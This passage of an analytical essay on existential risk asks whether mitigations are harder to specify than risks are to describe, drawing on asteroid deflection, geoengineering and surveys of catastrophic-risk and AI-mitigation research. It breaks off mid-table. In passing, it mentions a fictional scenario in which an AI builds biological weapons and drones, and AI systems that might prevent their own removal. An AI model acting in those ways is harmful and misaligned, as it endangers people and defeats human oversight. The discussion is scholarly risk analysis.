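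NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) then tested deflection. On 26 September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft at more than 22,000 kilometres per hour into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Before the impact, each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes. Astronomers could measure the change from Earth by radar and by timing variations in the pair's brightness. According to *NASA's asteroid-smashing DART spacecraft hit so hard*, a report on Space.com, the mission aimed to shorten the orbit by at least 73 seconds. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* (2023) gives the measured reduction as 33 minutes, plus or minus one minute, which is 27 times the minimum.

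If the spacecraft had only passed on its own momentum, the orbit would have shortened by about 7 minutes. The impact also threw out debris, and the recoil gave the asteroid an extra push. Engineers express this as a momentum enhancement factor, the total momentum transferred to the asteroid divided by the spacecraft's momentum. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* puts the factor between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the asteroid's mass, which nobody had measured directly. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached the asteroid pair in late 2026 and photographed the crater, which is as large as a stadium according to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that the team will determine the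 mass of Dimorphos, which should narrow the range for the factor.

DART is a fully specified measure, with a numerical test of success. It doesn't prove that people could deflect a much larger asteroid or one discovered a few months before impact. But engineers can reduce the remaining uncertainty about mass, structure and warning time by taking more measurements. A successful counterterrorism exercise gives weaker assurance, because terrorists may learn from it too.

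### No chance to learn from failure

Bostrom pointed out that trial and error can't work against extinction. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that this inability to learn from experience is a stronger reason than uncertainty to act early against rare catastrophes, and the strongest reason overall. Ordinary hazards are often uncertain too, but people can correct their mistakes in dealing with them.

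Less severe failures can sometimes supply the experience. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and nuclear power as cases of successful management, partly because operators record and study failures that kill nobody. In nuclear power, the meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected deaths round to zero. Chernobyl in 1986 was far worse, with about 35 deaths soon afterwards and about 4,000 projected early deaths from cancer, but the industry could still learn from it. The article acknowledges that a few decades may be too short to judge a system whose worst failures are very rare.

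Particle colliders offered no intermediate failures to learn from. A few experts worried that collisions between heavy nuclei at Brookhaven in New York and at CERN near Geneva might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Others thought this extremely unlikely or impossible. After an intensive assessment, the experiments went ahead and no such disaster occurred. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the experts may have assessed the danger correctly, or they may have taken a gamble and been lucky.

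Descriptions of existential risks are hard to test too. Nobody can observe many centuries to check Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. An untested description can still be useful, because a plausible danger is enough to justify research, but an untested mitigation may fail on the one occasion when people need it. Designers can reduce this problem by testing parts of a mitigation separately, as NASA did when it hit an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth.

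### An actor with authority and a motive

A mitigation needs somebody with the power and a reason to carry it out, whereas a virus can be dangerous whether or not any institution is responsible for stopping it.

Wiener contrasts two kinds of neglect. In the well-known "tragedy of the commons", each user of a shared resource, such as a fishery, gains by taking more, and together they ruin it. Societies can learn from the damage and agree on limits. In what Wiener calls the "tragedy of the uncommons", people misjudge and mismanage a rare catastrophe that they have never experienced. He names three causes:

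- **Unavailability.** People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. For a catastrophe without precedent, there is no example to recall.
- **Mass numbing.** Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so people may care little more about a billion deaths than about a million.
- **Underdeterrence.** The threat of a lawsuit or punishment has little effect on somebody whose mistake would also destroy the courts, or whose wealth would cover only a tiny part of the damage.

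The public is often more worried than experts about familiar dangers, but Wiener finds that it is less worried than they are about rare catastrophes. According to slides on his idea from an OECD conference, a crisis often prompts governments to regulate a risk, but an extremely rare catastrophe may come without a warning event. A tax on the expected damage, payable in advance, could partly replace the missing deterrent. But to set the tax, officials would need an estimate of the risk, and often there isn't one.

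Even a government that understands the danger may leave the cost to others, because protection from extinction is a global public good. Suppose a measure costs 10 billion dollars and brings benefits worth 100 billion, spread equally over 50 countries. Each country gains 2 billion, so none would pay for the measure alone, although together they would be far better off. If one large country received a quarter of the benefits, it would gain 25 billion and could sensibly pay the full cost.

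The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), distinguishes global public goods by whose effort determines the result. Asteroid defence depends on the best single effort, since one successful deflection protects everybody, while disease eradication depends on the weakest. Controls on dangerous technology often resemble eradication, because if 49 out of 50 countries regulate DNA sellers, an attacker can order from the fiftieth. A measure that depends on the weakest participant has to state how every country will join and what happens to one that refuses.

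A lack of motive mainly prevents a mitigation from being adopted, since a lawyer can draft a detailed treaty that no state will sign. But when nobody has the authority to carry out a mitigation, the specification itself is incomplete, because it assigns a duty to a body that doesn't exist or that has no power over the people it would need to regulate.

### Too early or too late

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's development, society can still control it, but people don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow", because businesses and habits have grown up around the technology.

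The dilemma only half supports the claim that mitigation is harder than description. People lack a good description of the risk at the early stage, and once they have one, they struggle to act on it. For example, scientists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. States did not sign the Montreal Protocol to phase them out until 1987, and it took effect in 1989.

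*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against several decades of experience. It finds that society's knowledge of a risk and its ability to control that risk vary separately, and it sorts past cases into six types.

| Type of risk | Example | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology that does harm in a familiar way | Air pollution from burning fuel | Good | Slow at first, then usually effective |
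| Complex system with precautions built in | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Limited | Strong, because a few skilled organisations run the facilities |
| Danger from research itself | Particle colliders | Very weak | Strong, because public bodies fund the work and can halt it |
| Newly discovered cause of harm | CFCs and the ozone layer | Weak at first | Difficult, because an industry already depends on the product |
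| Harm that depends on how people respond | Genetic enhancement of children | Weak | Difficult, because rules must govern many private choices |
| Loosely defined technology | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology | Weak | Difficult, because rules can miss their target |

The strictest form of the dilemma is therefore false, because a new technology may do harm in a way people already understand, and institutions may be able to control a danger they understand poorly. But artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, which account for most of the existential risks people might create, fall into the most difficult group.

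Vague terms make a measure especially hard to specify. Readers can follow a warning about "AI" even though the word covers chess programs, spam filters and systems that write software, but a legislator has to state exactly which systems a duty covers. A definition that is too broad burdens harmless products, while one that is too narrow lets developers escape the duty with a small change in design.

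Collingridge still proposed ways to control technology, meant to keep mistakes manageable. Genus and Stirling think later writers have overlooked many of them. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, to avoid depending heavily on any one of them, and to prefer technologies that are "corrigible", meaning that people can change them at reasonable cost once a fault appears. A system of many small power stations, for example, leaves more options than a few large ones. These remedies don't require anyone to predict the fault, but they offer much less protection if the fault could destroy civilisation before anyone corrected it.

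### Measures that create new risks

A measure can itself cause harm. The evacuation around Fukushima helped keep the public's radiation exposure low, but the disruption caused about fifty deaths among people who were already ill or elderly. Wiener warns that a badly chosen precaution against one catastrophe could contribute to another. In 1994, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that people who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it.

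Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation management, has produced the longest dispute of this kind. The reflecting particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them while greenhouse gases continued to trap heat. If the programme stopped suddenly after hiding a large amount of warming, it would cause what researchers call termination shock, in which much of that warming would arrive within a decade or so, far faster than crops and ecosystems could adjust.

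In a 2013 paper on "double catastrophe", Seth Baum and colleagues described the worst case for stratospheric geoengineering, in which a war or pandemic causes society to collapse, nobody can fly the aircraft that maintain the cooling, and rapid warming strikes the survivors. In 2021 Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp called this a latent risk, meaning one that stays dormant until another event triggers it. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) lists latent risk among the newer topics in a field that began by assessing each hazard separately.

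Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied in 2018 that the danger is smaller than many people assume. Operators would have several months to restart before temperatures rose sharply. States could keep spare aircraft in different countries, and any state able to resume the programme would have a strong reason to do so. If the world wanted to stop, it could reduce the cooling gradually.

The disagreement depends on how much warming the particles would be offsetting and whether a disaster could disable every capable state for months. If the amount of warming were small, there would be little shock. If it were large, Parker and Irvine's safeguards would protect much better against a political quarrel or a technical breakdown than against a nuclear war. Nobody has run such a programme, so neither side has an example to learn from.

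Unlike a description of climate change, a full specification would therefore have to include the spare capacity, the agreement about who restarts the programme and the schedule for ending it. It would also have to address the fear, mentioned in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, that the mere prospect of cheap cooling could weaken governments' willingness to cut emissions.

### Details that help an attacker

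Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Publishing the details of a measure can create such a hazard, as the earlier example of the duty on DNA sellers shows. If a regulator publishes the list of dangerous sequences, attackers learn which sequences are worth having and which the list omits. If it publishes the minimum length that triggers a check, they learn to order shorter pieces.

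If only the regulator and the sellers know the rules, outside researchers also can't look for mistakes in them. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Some protective measures come close to that standard. A national food reserve keeps most of its value when an attacker knows that it exists, but a list of forbidden sequences is much more sensitive to disclosure.

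A detailed description of a risk can also help someone cause it. The published account of the modified mousepox virus warned of a danger and also showed readers how to make a similar virus. An author who writes about engineered pandemics may therefore leave out steps on purpose. A vague warning can still persuade a government to take the subject seriously, but staff at a DNA company can't follow a vague rule.

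### Wicked problems

Planners met many of these difficulties long before anyone studied existential risk as a separate subject. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems such as poverty and street crime "wicked", meaning that they lack the clear structure of "tame" problems such as a chess puzzle, where the solver knows when they have finished.

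Rittel and Webber list ten properties of a wicked problem. Nobody can list all the possible solutions, and no test of a solution is final, because its consequences continue to spread. Each attempt has lasting effects. For example, a city can't build a motorway as an experiment and then remove it without trace. Each problem is also a symptom of other problems. Existential risks from technology share these properties, while asteroid deflection is mostly a tame problem, apart from the question of who may order a launch.

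Rittel and Webber also say that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because every description of it already points to a solution. This counts against the claim that describing a problem comes first and is easier. Somebody who blames poverty on poor schooling will propose better schools, while somebody who blames a lack of jobs will propose investment. The same happens with AI. Chin pairs intentional misuse with customer checks and stronger security, and unintentional harm with better accountability and the analysis of past failures. For a race between states that ends in war, the measures concern diplomacy more than AI. People who disagree about a measure may therefore also disagree about how to describe the risk, even if each of them found it easy to describe.

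### Vague descriptions and simple measures

Critics can argue that risks seem easier to describe only because people describe them less carefully than they specify mitigations. Chin writes that people mostly state the risk of extinction from AI in "comparatively vague" terms, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could lead to catastrophe. People who warn of a sudden loss of control often present disaster as the default result of building a superintelligence, without explaining how it would physically happen. To diagram a path to this disaster, Chin had to borrow a fictional scenario in which an AI creates biological weapons and builds drones. Chin acknowledges that each diagram covers only one scenario and includes no probabilities.

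A fair comparison holds the level of detail constant.

| Level of detail | Description of the risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | An engineered virus could kill everyone | Prevent the misuse of synthetic DNA |
| Mechanism | An attacker orders DNA, assembles a virus and releases it | Sellers check orders and refuse dangerous ones |
| Numbers | The probability of each step, with its uncertainty | The amount by which checks lower that probability |

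Both tasks are easy in the top row and very hard in the bottom row. In the middle row, the measure is somewhat harder to specify than the risk is to describe, because the order check needs an actor, a threshold and a means of enforcement, but people can do both.

Part of the difficulty is estimating the expected loss from a catastrophe. The economist Weitzman studied catastrophes with "tiny but highly unknown probabilities", such as extreme climate change, and concluded that an analyst's probability distribution for them tends to have a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing 1 trillion dollars, and each doubling of the loss halves its probability. A loss of 1 trillion adds 10 billion dollars to the expected loss (1 trillion × 0.01), and losses of 2 trillion, 4 trillion and so on each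 add another 10 billion. The total therefore depends on the largest loss the analyst includes, and the evidence is thinnest for the largest losses.

An analyst who can't estimate a risk usually can't estimate the absolute reduction from a measure either, but a relative estimate may still be possible. If half of all possible attacks pass through DNA sellers and checks would stop 80% of those, the risk falls by 40% whatever it was before. This estimate holds only if attackers don't switch to another route.

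Some measures need very little description of the risk. Ports quarantined ships for centuries before anyone knew that microbes cause disease. Nuclear engineers install several independent safety systems because they can't list every way a reactor might fail. A funder can suspend an experiment without a complete theory of what could go wrong, and resilience measures such as food reserves protect against several catastrophes. The drawback of acting with so little knowledge is waste. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that nuclear power and aviation may have too many precautions, some of them expensive or useless.

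### A narrower claim

A mitigation is not always harder to specify than a risk is to describe. It is easier to specify how to deflect an asteroid than to describe all the ways AI could go wrong, and a quarantine rule is much simpler than a reliable estimate of pandemic risk.

A narrower claim holds when people or capable AI systems can respond to a defence. In those cases, it is harder to specify a measure that will keep the risk below a stated level than to describe one plausible path to disaster. The description only has to show that the path is possible, whereas the measure has to work on paths its designers haven't imagined, against opponents who may know about it, and without having been fully tested.

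The narrower version gives no reason to put off partial measures. Checking DNA orders can be worthwhile even though it leaves other routes open, provided nobody mistakes it for a guarantee. But the narrower version does give designers a reason to look for steps that many paths share and that an attacker would find hard to avoid. Obtaining nuclear material is such a step, which makes controlling it useful. For AI, Chin's two paths suggest that such a step may exist for a sudden loss of control, when developers decide whether to build a superintelligent system, but not for a gradual one.

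## How does the research divide between assessing risks and designing measures?

If it is harder to specify a measure that works than to describe a risk, researchers may have published many more descriptions of risks than measures to reduce them. Counting each is difficult because few papers are labelled "assessment" or "mitigation", and many contain some of both. For example, a study of nuclear winter may estimate how far harvests would fall and then recommend food reserves.

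Three recent studies count academic papers on catastrophic risk, proposed measures for AI, and the steps that companies and authorities took after AI systems failed. None of them directly measures the ratio of assessment to mitigation, so evidence about the balance has to come from what they counted and left out.

### A count of academic papers

In July 2024 Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications, for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437 and grouped them by bibliographic coupling, a method that treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works.

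A shared reference links two documents more strongly when few other documents cite it. If *n* documents in the collection cite a work, it adds 1/*n* to the strength of the link between any two of them. A work that only two documents cite adds 1/2, while one that 200 documents cite adds 1/200. Software then looks for clusters of documents with strong links to one another.

Jehn and colleagues removed the roughly half of the documents that had no connection to the main group. They also removed tiny clusters and clusters on other subjects, since some writers use "existential risk" for a threat to a single patient or industry. That left 1,105 documents, about a third of the original set, in ten clusters. Yearly output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, which would be roughly 40 documents in 2023, and slightly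 fewer concern climate change.

The table below lists the clusters, with examples of measures from the documents that Jehn and colleagues describe.

| Cluster | Main subjects | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, duties to future generations, ways to estimate probabilities | Few, beyond arguments for giving prevention priority |
| Artificial intelligence | Types of danger, doubts about the danger, social effects, the moral status of digital minds | Mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, systems that learn human preferences |
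| Climate change | Paths from warming to catastrophe, security, the dangers of emergency responses | Reform of global governance |
| Governance | Basic concepts, models of global governance, solar geoengineering | A universal peace treaty, citizens' assemblies on new technology |
| Pandemics | History, public perception, lessons from Covid-19, diseases that come from animals | More investment in health planning |
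| Transhumanism | Changes to human bodies and minds | Biological enhancement to make people behave more morally |
| Global resilience and food security | Loss of sunlight or electricity and its effect on food | Protein from microbes, food from leaves, island refuges |
| Risk management and mitigation | Interacting crises, lessons from past disasters | Regulation of transformative technologies, science diplomacy |
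| Reasoning and risk | Biases in judgement, events that nobody predicts | Border closures for island nations |
| Emerging biotechnologies | Possible futures for synthetic biology, surveys of coming developments | None that stands out |

Most of these clusters concern what might go wrong, how people should think about it or who should govern it. Food security is the only cluster in which much of the work involves designing and comparing things people could build. This judgement is based on summaries of the main documents. Jehn and colleagues sorted the literature by topic and did not record whether each document assessed a risk or proposed a measure.

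The AI papers also mostly describe risks. One overview, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, summarises research on possible solutions as well as dangers, but most of the others explain, rank or dispute the risks. Jehn and colleagues also read the documents outside the main group and picked out six on AI. Only one was about solutions, and it discussed whether the United Nations could help to manage AI.

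### Risk management and emergency food

Much of the research in the risk management and mitigation cluster analyses how crises spread, although the cluster's title suggests a focus on measures. One paper argues that modern disasters combine into "mega-crises" that traditional planning cannot handle. Another tries to map every kind of risk, from local floods to supervolcanoes, and a third finds that failing networks and interrupted businesses often spread a catastrophe from one system to the next.

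Some of its documents study subjects other than global catastrophes, such as how Covid-19 disrupted food supply chains and transport, or whether climate change makes governments more likely to default on their debts. The closest to a measure is the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model of how regulators should spread the risks of a transformative technology over time. A planner could use all of this to decide where a measure is needed, but would still have to design it.

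The food cluster developed differently. It began with two papers in 2015, and most later ones build on them. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce compared the cost-effectiveness of many foods that people could produce after a catastrophe, and Seth Baum and colleagues mapped ways to make the food system more resilient. Researchers have since studied chemically synthesized food, microbial protein and leaves, and whether people could get adequate nutrition from such a diet. Each food option is a narrow enough topic for another team to check the result and improve on it.

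The cluster's definitions help explain why this was possible. An "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario" is any event, such as a huge eruption, that puts enough particles into the air to block sunlight and cool the Earth. A "global catastrophic infrastructure loss" is a worldwide failure of the electrical grid, which a large geomagnetic storm might cause. Both definitions group hazards by their effect on food. Someone designing a food for a world with less sunlight needs to know how dark and cold it will be, but not how likely a nuclear war is. Papers in the cluster mention nuclear war mainly as a reason for the research.

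Fewer people do this work than one might expect from the number of papers. A small group of authors wrote most of the food cluster, and several of them are among the most prolific in the field. Publishing a paper also doesn't amount to preparation. A published process for making protein from microbes would still need factories, power and somebody to order production before it could feed anyone.

### Work that a keyword search misses

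A researcher can design a useful measure without using the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". Jehn led a study of how farmed seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, but it uses neither phrase, so the search for his own review missed it. Jehn and colleagues suggest that, while many of the documents they found discuss broad ideas, the author of a technical study may see no need to connect the details to those ideas. For example, a researcher can test a treatment for a single virus out of fear of a global catastrophe and still write only about the virus.

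Deflecting an asteroid is the best-specified measure discussed so far, yet Jehn and colleagues found research on asteroids and comets "clearly missing" from their collection. They think this may be because an impact is unlikely soon and its effects would resemble those of a supervolcano or a nuclear winter. Astronomers and engineers also have their own journals, which may be another reason.

Much technical work on AI is also missing, because researchers often publish it on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which scholarly catalogues do not cover. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 attempt to gather AI research from many sources, which found that only a small fraction had appeared in conventional academic outlets.

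These gaps could make the research look unbalanced even if it is not. Suppose researchers have written 500 papers that assess risks and 500 that design measures. If 60% of the assessment papers use the search phrases but only 20% of the design papers do, a search will find 300 assessment papers and 100 design papers, a ratio of three to one.

But the search also missed a lot of assessment research. Climate scientists have simulated the weather after a nuclear war, and other teams have used the results to estimate the loss of food. Most of that research has no bibliographic link to the field, because scientists were studying nuclear war long before anyone coined the two phrases. The same is true of work on extreme climate change and on simultaneous harvest failures in several major farming regions. Jehn and colleagues show that their count is incomplete, but they do not estimate what share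 of assessment or mitigation research the search captured, so it is unclear how much the count understates mitigation.

The count therefore describes one research community, and other communities have different priorities. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the United Nations digital library for mentions of existential hazards and found that 69% concerned nuclear war, but nuclear war has no cluster of its own in the collection of Jehn and colleagues. One of the few papers on nuclear war that do connect to the field calculates that 100 nuclear weapons are enough for any one state's deterrent. That gives a government a number to aim for, but leaves open how rival states would check each other's stocks.

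### Proposed measures for AI

Catalogues of AI risks and AI measures avoid the problem of search phrases because their compilers choose documents by subject and extract the entries. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues released in 2024, is a public database of published descriptions of AI risks. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains more than 1,600 "risk formulations".

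Several of the same researchers then compiled a matching catalogue of measures, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025). They extracted 831 measures from 13 prominent documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and a Californian bill. They counted as a measure any action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk.

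The two catalogues contain about two descriptions of a risk for every measure. This ratio is a poor measure of how the research divides, because Slattery's team carried out a comprehensive review, while Saeri and colleagues made a rapid scan of documents they already considered important. The entries are also not equivalent, since several authors may word the same risk differently, and a single measure, such as the power to shut a system down, can address dozens of risks.

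The number of measures counted depends heavily on how finely each document divides its advice. A profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied 203 entries and a British government paper 170, together 45% of the catalogue. The Californian bill supplied ten, but a law with ten enforceable duties could change what companies do more than a voluntary list of 203 suggestions.

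Saeri and colleagues sorted the measures into four categories with 23 subcategories.

| Category | Measures | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing, rules for data, monitoring after release |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management, duties of boards, rules for halting development |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Disclosure of risks, documentation, reports of incidents |
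| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Protection against theft, filters, limits on a system's behaviour |
| Outside the four categories | 16 | 2% | General aims such as a safety culture |

The catalogue lists only measures, but much of the work in its two largest subcategories is risk assessment. These are testing and auditing, with 127 entries, and risk management, with 125, and together they make up 30% of the catalogue. An evaluation may show that an AI system can help somebody make a weapon, but the danger stays the same until the developer restricts the system, retrains it or cancels its release. The committee behind the American "Red Book" of 1983 would have classed many of the entries in these subcategories as risk assessment, not risk management.

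The catalogue has only nine entries for model alignment, its term for technical methods of making a system follow human values and intentions. This does not mean that few people work on alignment, because the 13 documents mostly advise organisations on how to manage AI, and a government can recommend an audit more easily than a training method that nobody has perfected. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a measure appears does not show how important it is or how many companies use it.

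### How specific the entries are

The catalogue mixes precise actions with broad aims. "Multi-party authorization" means that no single employee can approve a dangerous step, and an inspector could check whether a company had such a rule. A requirement to verify customers' identities is similarly precise. The broad aims include "avoiding hype", "safety-first culture" and "trustworthy AI practices". Saeri and colleagues could not fit these into any subcategory, and they note that a condition such as a company's risk culture is hard to translate into discrete actions.

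Between these extremes, an entry can sound more specific than it is. One document tells organisations to "implement AI alignment validation system" and links this to the risk that an AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones. This identifies who must act and which risk the measure addresses, but it doesn't explain how to validate a system's goals. An organisation could therefore claim to have complied by installing software with that name.

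The 13 documents also use common terms inconsistently. "Red teaming" means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails, but the documents use the term for different methods and assign the work to different people. All of them discuss risk management, but their definitions vary in scope. In an earlier survey of AI experts, 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about "enterprise risk management", the highest share for any practice listed. Two companies could therefore both promise red teaming and risk management but do quite different things.

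The links between measures and risks are incomplete as well. Seven of the 13 documents connect their measures to risks explicitly, two do so only by implication, and four make no connection. Saeri and colleagues report that many measures are proposed without specifying which risk they should reduce, and they call a full mapping between the two catalogues a critical next step. They did not assess how well any measure works, what it costs, or whether it strengthens or weakens others, so readers can use the catalogue to find recommended measures but not to choose between them.

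The documents also concentrate on companies that develop or deploy the most capable systems, and contain less about what regulators, buyers, users or affected communities could do. That matters because no single developer can prevent the gradual loss of control described earlier.

### What people did after AI systems failed

Popchanovska and colleagues argue that a list of measures should draw on what happens after real failures as well as on published frameworks. They collected 9,705 news articles from three databases of AI incidents: one run by the OECD, the AI Incident Database, and the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers other automated systems.

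The researchers gave the articles to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and told it to list only the actions each article reported. The final set contained actions from 6,893 articles, or 71% of the total. The model then proposed categories in batches of 2,000 incidents, and the researchers compared its proposals by hand with the taxonomy of Saeri and colleagues. Where an action did not fit, they created a new subcategory. The model then labelled the actions in each article with up to five subcategories.

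The comparison produced four new categories:

- Corrective and restrictive actions limit or withdraw a system after a failure. Air Canada, for example, suspended its chatbot after an incident that cost the airline 482 dollars in refunds.
- Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions include lawsuits, prosecutions and official investigations. In one American case, two lawyers had to pay 5,000 dollars for submitting six citations that an AI system had invented.
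- Financial, economic and market controls include compensation for victims, economic sanctions and bans on selling a product.
- Avoidance and denial covers organisations that reject responsibility or deny that any harm took place.

The researchers also added two subcategories to the existing categories, one for investigating the causes of an incident and one for training and supporting people. In all, the number of subcategories rose from 23 to 32, an increase of 39%. The model assigned 23,994 labels, 9,629 (40%) of them from the new subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% expansion, comparing the 9,629 new labels with the 14,365 that matched the old subcategories.

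The large share of new labels suggests that framework writers think mostly about what a developer should do in advance, and much less about withdrawal, punishment and compensation. It does not show that they missed 40% of real mitigation, because some of the labelled responses do not reduce risk. Popchanovska and colleagues say that denial, for example, serves to limit liability. Their example of the model's output, from an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, lists the removal of more than 50 channels alongside an apology, which may matter to parents but does not remove any videos.

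The labelling is also somewhat uncertain. Saeri and colleagues had tried language models for the same kind of extraction and found that they sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures, so people did that work instead. Popchanovska and colleagues used a different model and reviewed 300 of the labelled texts, revising the instructions until they agreed with its labels. Different instructions changed the share of labels in each category by only 1 to 3%. This shows that the method is stable, but the model could still make the same mistakes under each set of instructions.

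Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what people did but did not follow each case to see whether the failure happened again, so they did not test what works, despite their paper's title. The incidents are also far smaller than a global catastrophe, and several of the added categories depend on that smaller scale. For example, courts can fine a law firm because both still exist after the error. Only the threat of a fine could help prevent extinction, and the underdeterrence that Wiener described would weaken that threat. Withdrawing a system is more promising if somebody notices the danger in time and the system cannot prevent its own removal.

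### Why measures may be scarcer

In the literature that uses the field's own vocabulary, there does seem to be more description and assessment of risks than design of measures. The best-supported explanation is that people who design measures publish elsewhere, as with the seaweed study, the research on asteroids and the technical work on AI. Similarly, Jehn and colleagues observe that most government agencies deal with particular hazards, not with catastrophic risk as a category, so a health ministry that improves its pandemic plans will probably describe the work as public health.

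The field's age is another likely factor. Researchers in a new field have to agree on what they are studying before they can divide the work. Between 2000 and 2010, most papers were on foundations and governance, and researchers turned to practical subjects such as food later. If age were the main cause, the share of papers on measures should rise over time. The growth of the food cluster since 2015 fits that expectation, but governance is also a practical subject, and its share of papers has steadily declined.

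Academic incentives could also favour describing risks over designing measures. A philosopher can write a paper on the concept of existential risk alone, and scholars in many disciplines may cite it. Designing a measure may require engineers, lawyers and officials, and the result may interest only specialists. No journal is devoted to the whole field, so researchers have to satisfy editors with other interests. This explanation is plausible, but the food researchers are a counterexample, because they work mainly on measures and publish more than almost anyone else in the field.

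Secrecy should have its greatest effect where details would help an attacker, as with the lists that DNA companies use to check orders. The biotechnology cluster does contain few measures, but secrecy need not be the reason, because many of its papers are not about catastrophes. A laboratory that hides the details of its defences may also hide its assessment of how an attack would work, so secrecy could make both kinds of research look scarcer without changing the ratio between them.

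Cost explains the lack of tests better than it explains the lack of proposals. Testing asteroid deflection took a space mission, but a researcher can compare emergency foods on paper for little more than the cost of their own time. If money were the only obstacle, the literature should contain many detailed designs awaiting funding for a trial, but most proposals are still too vague to test.

The Open Philanthropy totals that Cremer and Kemp reported do not show how much funding went to assessing risks and how much to designing measures, because they divide the money by hazard. A grant for AI safety, for example, can pay for a forecast of when dangerous systems will arrive or for a method of controlling them.

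Searching by hazard and method, with terms such as "asteroid deflection" or "microbial protein", could help distinguish between these explanations. If designers mainly publish elsewhere, the search should turn up many of the missing measures. If incentives or costs discourage people from designing measures at all, it should find few, except for hazards that a wealthy agency or a dedicated group of researchers already works on.

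## Does better risk assessment lead to better choices of measure?

Researchers on existential risk have put much of their effort into describing and assessing dangers. This work could improve protection if it helped people choose between measures. But an estimate affects a choice only if a different estimate would have led to a different choice. The usefulness of an assessment therefore depends on the decision as well as on the quality of the research.

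### When an estimate changes a decision

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, in any unit, and a measure costing 10 would halve its probability. If the probability without the measure is *p*, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × *p* × 1,000, or 500*p*. It is worth buying when 500*p* is more than 10, which means when *p* is above 2%. In general, a measure is worth its cost when:

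p > C / (r × L)

Here *C* is the cost of the measure, *r* is the share of the risk it removes and *L* is the loss.

If experts place the probability between 3% and 30%, the whole range is above the 2% threshold, and the planner should buy the measure. Another decade of research might narrow the range to 10–12%, but the decision would stay the same. If the range is instead 0.5% to 10%, it includes the threshold, and further research may show that the money would be better spent elsewhere.

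A planner can calculate how much such research is worth. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 0.5% or 10%. The average is 5.25%, so a planner who has to decide today should buy the measure, for an expected net gain of 16.25 (500 × 0.0525 − 10). But if the true figure is 0.5%, the planner will have spent 10 to prevent an expected loss of 2.5. A study that revealed the true figure in advance would have a 50% chance of avoiding that waste of 7.5, so the planner should pay up to 3.75 for it. Decision analysts call this the value of information.

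The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If it removed only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the probability would have to exceed 10%. A planner may therefore learn more from testing a measure than from refining the risk estimate. When the possible loss is extinction, *L* is so large that the threshold falls close to zero and almost any effective measure passes. A planner with a fixed budget then has to estimate how much risk each measure would remove for its cost and rank them accordingly.

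### Ten ways to estimate a probability

Risk assessments can change a decision only if their methods can show whether a probability is above or below the threshold. In *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) complained that researchers and commissions had called the risk of human extinction high without using a rigorous method to produce any of their figures. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) later collected 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods, some of which nobody had yet applied to existential risk.

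The methods' ratings are informal judgements based on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles and expresses doubt. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether the results help with policy and communication.

| Method | How it produces an estimate | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
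|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from general facts, such as humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extends past records, or multiplies the probabilities of a few steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
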